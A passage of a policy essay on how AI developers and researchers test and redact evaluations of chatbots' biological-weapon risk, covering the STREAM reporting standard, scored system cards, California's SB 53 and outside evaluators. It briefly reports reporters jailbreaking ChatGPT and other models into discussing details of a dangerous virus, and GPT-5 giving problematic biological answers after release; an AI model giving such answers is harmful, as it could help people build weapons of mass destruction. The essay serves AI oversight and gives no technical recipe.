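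Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, gives a different version of what seems to be the same story. He writes that Casagrande brought the container to the White House in early 2023 and that Claude had recommended its contents. Casagrande may well have been the colleague the newspaper doesn't name, but if both accounts describe the same box, they can't both be right about the chatbot. The newspaper's version is probably more reliable because the newspaper interviewed Esvelt, who says he was the one who asked the chatbot, but no published record settles the matter.

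The box made an abstract risk concrete for people with little time and perhaps no training in biology. It could show them that an expert advised by a chatbot had gathered the ingredients. Hiebert goes much further, taking it as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But a biologist had selected and checked the contents, and nobody had assembled them. The demonstration did not test whether a novice could have selected, checked or assembled them, or whether Esvelt could have compiled the same list without a chatbot.

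Anthropic also briefed officials in private. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a fuller private briefing. He said the officials and researchers the company had already briefed all found the results "disquieting".

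The approach drew attention. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported concern from both parties after the hearing. By November, some officials were trying the technology themselves. Business Insider's *Biden's cabinet wants to know if ChatGPT can make a bioweapon* (2023), citing Politico, reported that one cabinet member had asked ChatGPT whether it knew how to make such a weapon. Questioning the public version is an easy independent check, but it mainly tests the safeguards rather than the underlying model's knowledge.

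Private briefings are harder to correct than published results. Casagrande told the Senate forum that, in RAND's exercise with his company, teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one. He called the finding preliminary. RAND's final report, published the next month, found no statistically significant advantage of that kind. Casagrande may have seen earlier scores or used "significantly" in its everyday sense. Readers can spot the discrepancy because his statement and RAND's scores are both public. If he had made the claim only in a closed meeting, the officials there might have continued to believe it.

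At the White House, the people who presented the evidence had also chosen it, and there is no public account of a sceptic being asked to challenge them. The NSABB had examined secret evidence more carefully in the influenza dispute, and it published the dissenters' reasons as well as the majority's. A similar panel could have examined Esvelt's prompts, had somebody attempt the same task with a search engine, and published only its conclusion.

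### After the private warnings

Private disclosure did bring some changes. Amodei testified that Anthropic had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful questions about biology and had built systems to detect users who sought such answers. He also said the company was piloting a process for telling other developers about risks it discovered. Esvelt defends private warnings by arguing that companies can't fix a problem if no expert has told them about it.

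The case for going to the press is that these fixes were too limited. Nearly three years after the White House demonstration, the newspaper's reporters used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the virus featured there. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse one subject, but the reporters could still get detailed answers about it from one of the company's models. Sanderford said the gap was intentional because that model was less likely to provide harmful information. That may be a reasonable policy, but the fix was less complete than an outsider might have assumed.

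Warnings from inside a company may not be enough either. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-5, which OpenAI had internally flagged as high-risk in the summer of 2025. According to the report, staff kept finding problematic biological answers after the model's release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Blocking them is a real drawback, and the lower rating may have been justified, but outsiders can't judge the decision without the evidence behind it.

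It is less clear that publicity achieved more. Google told the newspaper that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, but did not say whether the reporters' questions had prompted the change. Fortune (2026) reported that AI chief executives urged Congress in June 2026 to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen and record their orders. The MIT classroom study had called for universal screening three years earlier, so the newspaper deserves at most a small part of the credit.

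Esvelt and other scientists told the newspaper that they worried about giving bad actors a road map, but hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. That hope justifies publishing which products' safeguards failed and how often, but not the ideas for delivery, because a company can receive those in private while the public learns whether it has fixed the problem.

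The government also needs officials who can assess private warnings. By April 2026, several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch and had not been replaced. A White House official told the newspaper that staff on the council and at several agencies were still working on biodefence. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had closed the council's health security unit and removed the entire staff of its own pandemic preparedness office, which it revived that spring when Ebola spread in Africa.

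## How outsiders can check redacted results

Most people who assess this research see only what its authors publish, unlike the experts whom The New York Times consulted, who could read the chatbot conversations. Two reviews from 2025 show how much outsiders can learn from published material. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin of the AI developer Cohere and twelve colleagues, examines the evidence that AI increases the risk of biological attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, examined the biological tests that eight AI developers use.

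### What two reviews could not find out

Peppin and colleagues compared four tests of language models: the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's attack-planning exercise, OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. The reviewers had to write "not specified" in several places. RAND did not name its models. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but not the number or expertise of the participants, and the reviewers could not tell whether the result was statistically significant.

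They also found faults in the designs, such as small samples and the classroom exercise's lack of a control group, which publishing more detail would not have fixed. Anthropic's Claude 3 test compared the model with the internet and may have been sound, but outsiders cannot judge it without basic facts such as the number of participants. Publishing that number would not have helped an attacker.

The missing information also led to a mistake in the review. According to the caption of the comparison table, every study that made a comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk. That is true of the main results from RAND and OpenAI, but the row for Claude 3 lists the significance as unclear. In the caption, the reviewers counted an unreported result as non-significant, and a reader who sees only the caption will think the evidence is more consistent than it is.

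In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which first appeared in December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk, though they warned against dismissing the possibility of a future one. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper was soon out of date, because by April 2025 OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment" and judged that its models were approaching high risk. "Reversed" is too strong, since OpenAI's trial had tested GPT-4 and the later judgement concerned newer models. But the post is right that a review of published trials describes models that are already old, and outsiders can't update it if the newer evidence stays inside the companies.

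Epoch AI's review, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, covered more recent tests and found larger gaps. As far as they could tell, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said publicly whether they tested their models for biological risk. Concern about information hazards can't explain this omission, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a developer ran a test.

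Anthropic had published the most, with ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, but Ho and Berg still could not interpret an important result. In one trial, people tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic would have treated a fivefold improvement over the internet alone as a sign of significant additional risk, and it put performance with the internet alone at 25%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, because the largest possible improvement was fourfold. The threshold may have been reasonable if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores.

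Ho and Berg accept that a developer may have good reason to keep a rubric secret, but they doubt that information hazards explain the other omissions, such as who did the red-teaming and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Because of the omissions, they write, they could do little more than take the companies' statements "on trust".

Ho and Berg treat the limits of the tests as a separate problem. Written tests don't show whether a novice could learn manual laboratory skills or get access to a suitable laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

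Outsiders also have trouble comparing companies' models. Ho and Berg could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's acquisition trial, though they considered the two companies' models about equally capable overall. Outside testers can make some comparisons possible by giving several companies' models the same tests. The UK institute tested five models in May 2024, and RAND's analyses together covered more than 30. But the testers in two of these assessments did not name the models, so readers could not use the results to compare products.

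### What STREAM asks developers to print

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to prevent such gaps. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can satisfy all of them with a badly designed test, as long as readers get enough information to see its flaws.

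Developers don't lose credit for leaving out sensitive details if the report confirms that an independent party has seen them and includes that party's statement. For example, a developer might write that it had left out its testers' methods for getting round the safeguards, and that a government institute had seen them and considered the attempt thorough. Readers would then know what kind of material was missing, who had seen it and what they thought.

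The main criteria that affect redaction are these:

| Subject | What the report should include | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | One question with an answer, and whether it is typical | Sensitive parts, if readers can still see how complex the task is |
| Marking | Who or what graded the answers, how, and how closely graders agreed | Graders' identities, and the full rubric if the report describes it |
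| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and how hard testers tried to get round them | The methods of getting round them, if a third party has seen these |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | Prompts, tools, time limits and any extra training | Sensitive details, if an outsider vouches for the work |
| Scores | Averages or maximums, margins of error and the number of runs | No specific exception |
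| Conclusions | The evidence for them, what would have changed them, and any notable disagreements | Sensitive parts of the disagreements |

Developers may also withhold other details when they reasonably believe publishing them would be against the public interest, again with a statement from a third party.

The criteria on conclusions could be especially useful where much of the evidence is secret, because a report that meets them can show readers whether the hidden evidence mattered and whether people who had seen it disagreed about the risk. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary developer that has privately assessed 12 threat scenarios. The developer says that it can't describe these assessments in detail, but that they were an important part of its case. It also reports that three of the eight people on its safety team disagreed with its interpretation of the risk,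 and explains what each of them thought.

In the same example, the developer had told the British and American government institutes beforehand which results would lead it to raise the model's risk level. Without such a commitment, a company can look at its results first and then decide they are not worrying.

Amazon's attack-planning trial shows that a developer can publish much about its criteria. Gupta and colleagues define which participants count as non-experts, which stages of an attack the plans had to cover and what Amazon would treat as material uplift. They also list the qualities that graders scored, such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and report that Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. An attacker could not learn from this how to improve a biological plan, but readers can use it to question whether Amazon measured the right things.

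One weakness of STREAM as a check on redaction is that it protects company secrets as well as the public. McCaslin and colleagues did not want to require developers to disclose anything they believe could endanger national security, reveal proprietary methods or "otherwise be inappropriate to share publicly". The last phrase could cover almost anything. The outside party's statement limits abuse, but the standard only suggests that this party be a government institute, so a developer could choose someone friendlier.

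The second is that the current version covers question sets but not red-team exercises or uplift studies. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice that researchers running uplift studies report how they recruited participants, how much experience and training participants had with AI, what steps kept the control group from using it, and which effects the study was too small to detect. This advice is sensible but is not part of the scored standard. A developer could therefore get full marks for its question sets without reporting how many people took part in its uplift trial.

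### Three developers' reports, scored

McCaslin and two of her co-authors, Tom Reed and Luca Righetti, later applied the STREAM standard to three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect the companies' usual reporting practices and don't show that any company broke a commitment. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, 16 of the 23 criteria counted were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven.

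Individual tests scored much lower than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The scorers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might disagree with some of their judgements. To limit the effect of personal opinion, two of them scored most tests separately before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object.

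None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed the developer's conclusions. Developers may have withheld the questions and some of the elicitation detail because publishing them would be hazardous. The scorers would still have given credit for these items if an outside party had vouched for the hidden material, but no report earned credit that way. There is little security reason to leave out what would have changed the developer's conclusions.

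One test of Claude Opus 4 used 33 private questions on biological weapons. Anthropic described the subject in general terms but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required isolated facts or reasoning and planning. Anthropic could have shown this by publishing a single masked question, with much less risk of contaminating later tests than publishing the whole set.

In the other two reports, readers mostly needed harmless information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the scorers added experts' results from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Its abilities look considerably more serious in this comparison than in one with older models. The scorers note, however, that the experts took a harder version of one of the tests,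 which favours Gemini in that comparison.

Outsiders can sometimes check the results of a secret test without anyone publishing the test. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model chose one answer to each question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models the harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

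OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so there is no reason to suspect concealment. SecureBio could run the check because it had the questions and could access both models. Readers had to trust SecureBio's marking, but they no longer depended only on the company that made the models. This kind of check works for question sets but would not work for a trial with people, which outsiders would have to rerun in full.

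The results cover only three reports, all from companies that were already more open than most. The scorers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The long card for Mythos Preview supports this, although Anthropic still left out harmless facts such as who graded the protocols.

### What the law requires

STREAM is voluntary, but California requires some disclosure under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

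Under the Act, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can fulfil these obligations. The firm says developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Public safety is the most relevant ground for redacting biological details, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* does not mention it in its summary of the redactions allowed in frameworks.

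A developer that redacts a document under the Act has to describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties would have improved several of the studies in this field. RAND explained two of its omissions but not the others, and a reader of a system card often can't tell whether a fact was withheld because it would help an attacker or because it would help a competitor. If developers gave a reason for each omission, critics could accept that an acquisition route was left out and still object to leaving out a model's name.

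The duty to explain redactions may have little effect in practice, because the Act calls for summaries of risk assessments. A developer can leave the rubric, the number of participants and the failed attempts out of a short summary and argue that it has redacted nothing. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card after the Act had taken effect and did not mark where it had left out hazardous details. That may well have been lawful, both because a summary can omit details and because the company did not release the model to the public. But it shows that the duty doesn't necessarily produce a list of what is missing.

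The duty to keep the original matters only if somebody with authority asks to see it. The state's attorney general can enforce the Act, but independent researchers have no right under it to read the redacted text. In principle, keeping the original for five years gives officials enough time to compare a reassuring summary with the full record after something has gone wrong. This is less useful to a reader deciding now whether to believe the summary.

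The Act also applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Universities, RAND and nonprofits such as Active Site can redact their own studies as they see fit. *California SB 53* (2025) concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks one day and that further legislation may then be needed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on officials. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full report on a model's safety, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may leave out of it anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

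This arrangement has an advantage over California's, because officials receive the full report without first having to suspect a problem. They can compare it with the public summary and ask about any differences. But they have to protect confidential information, so the public may never hear about an objection, whether the company resolves it or ignores it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to defend a redaction under it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined features of both approaches. It would have required developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" and allowed the attorney general to request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers later amended the bill to bring it closer to California's law.

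### Outside reviewers with the full report

Developers can also show an outside reviewer everything and let the reviewer publish a verdict. This can produce substantive criticism, as it did when METR reviewed Anthropic's section on AI-driven research. Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons would benefit from the same kind of review.

The first difficulty is finding an independent reviewer. Few people know enough about biological weapons to judge the hidden material, and developers have already hired many of them. Peppin and colleagues list Gryphon Scientific as the outside party in three of the four tests they compared. Its staff would have been well qualified to review any of these studies, but in most cases they would have been reviewing their own work. Amazon's trial raises a similar concern because several of the paper's authors work for Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that helped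 develop the criteria.

If the developer chooses the reviewer, it can pick someone likely to agree with it, and a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A university or government institute could instead choose the reviewer from a list of people who have disclosed their financial ties. The developer could still object to a reviewer on security grounds, as long as it published the number of objections.

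Reviewers' access matters as much as who they are. A reviewer who reads only the finished, unredacted report can check whether the public summary is fair, but not whether the developer left out a test it ran. To judge a trial like the one with Mythos Preview, a reviewer would need at least the rubric, a sample of the protocols and each participant's scores.

The developer and the reviewer should also agree in advance on what the reviewer may say. One workable rule is that the reviewer writes the public statement, and the developer may remove only hazardous details and must note how many passages it removed. STREAM requires narrower statements. An outsider might confirm that testers made a serious effort to get round a model's safeguards without judging whether the model is safe. Readers could easily mistake this for approval of the developer's whole case, so the statement should specify what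 the outsider did not examine.

### Tests and records held by governments

Government institutes can avoid some of these problems because they write their own tests and employ their own experts. They may also have access to secret information about real threats, which a company can't properly assess.

Ho and Berg observe that outside testers may not get the latest models in time, and that a company may find it simpler to do the work itself. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, testing before release sometimes happens under considerable time pressure. An institute that has had a model for only a few days can report what it found, but finding nothing alarming would be weak evidence of safety. The institute should therefore publish how long it had, which version it tested and whether the safeguards were on.

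Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers deposit their plan in a secure archive at one of these institutes before starting an uplift study. Independent specialists would review the methods. Only approved auditors could read the plan, so the researchers could describe dangerous tasks in full. After the study, an auditor could check whether the researchers had followed the plan.

Such an archive could have settled much of the argument over whether OpenAI should have relied on a single test of total accuracy in its GPT-4 trial. If OpenAI had deposited its plan, an institute could have announced which measure the company had chosen beforehand, without revealing any of the tasks. The specialists might also have questioned the strict correction for multiple comparisons before the trial began.

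If the archive were completely secret, a developer could deposit ten plans and publish only the three most reassuring results. The institute could prevent this by publishing a short entry for every study, with the date, the number of participants and the general type of test. Anyone could then ask what had happened to the other seven studies. The entries would draw little attention to dangerous ideas if they described the subject only as "biology".

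### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work within a developer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

An evaluator embedded in a company could see what a reviewer of the finished report would miss, such as abandoned tests, early drafts of a risk assessment and the reasons for changing a threshold. The evaluator could also ask staff whether they agreed with the published conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report internal disagreements. If a developer reports none, readers cannot tell whether that is true, but an embedded evaluator would have a much better chance of finding out.

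The arrangement also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, which controls the building, the computers and who is invited to meetings. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may come to share their assumptions. They may also sign confidentiality agreements like the one that prevented David Relman from naming the chatbot he tested. If they do, the public would learn very little of the well-informed criticism they give the company.

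For biological tests, the terms on which embedded evaluators work will matter more than the promise to admit them. An outside body should appoint them, and only that body should be able to remove them. They should have access to the rubrics and raw results, and enough biological expertise, or expert help, to understand them. They should also be free to say publicly that they disagree with a decision, even when they can't publish the reason. A sentence such as "we do not think the evidence supports this conclusion" reveals no dangerous information, and an independent evaluator would be of little use if the company could block it.
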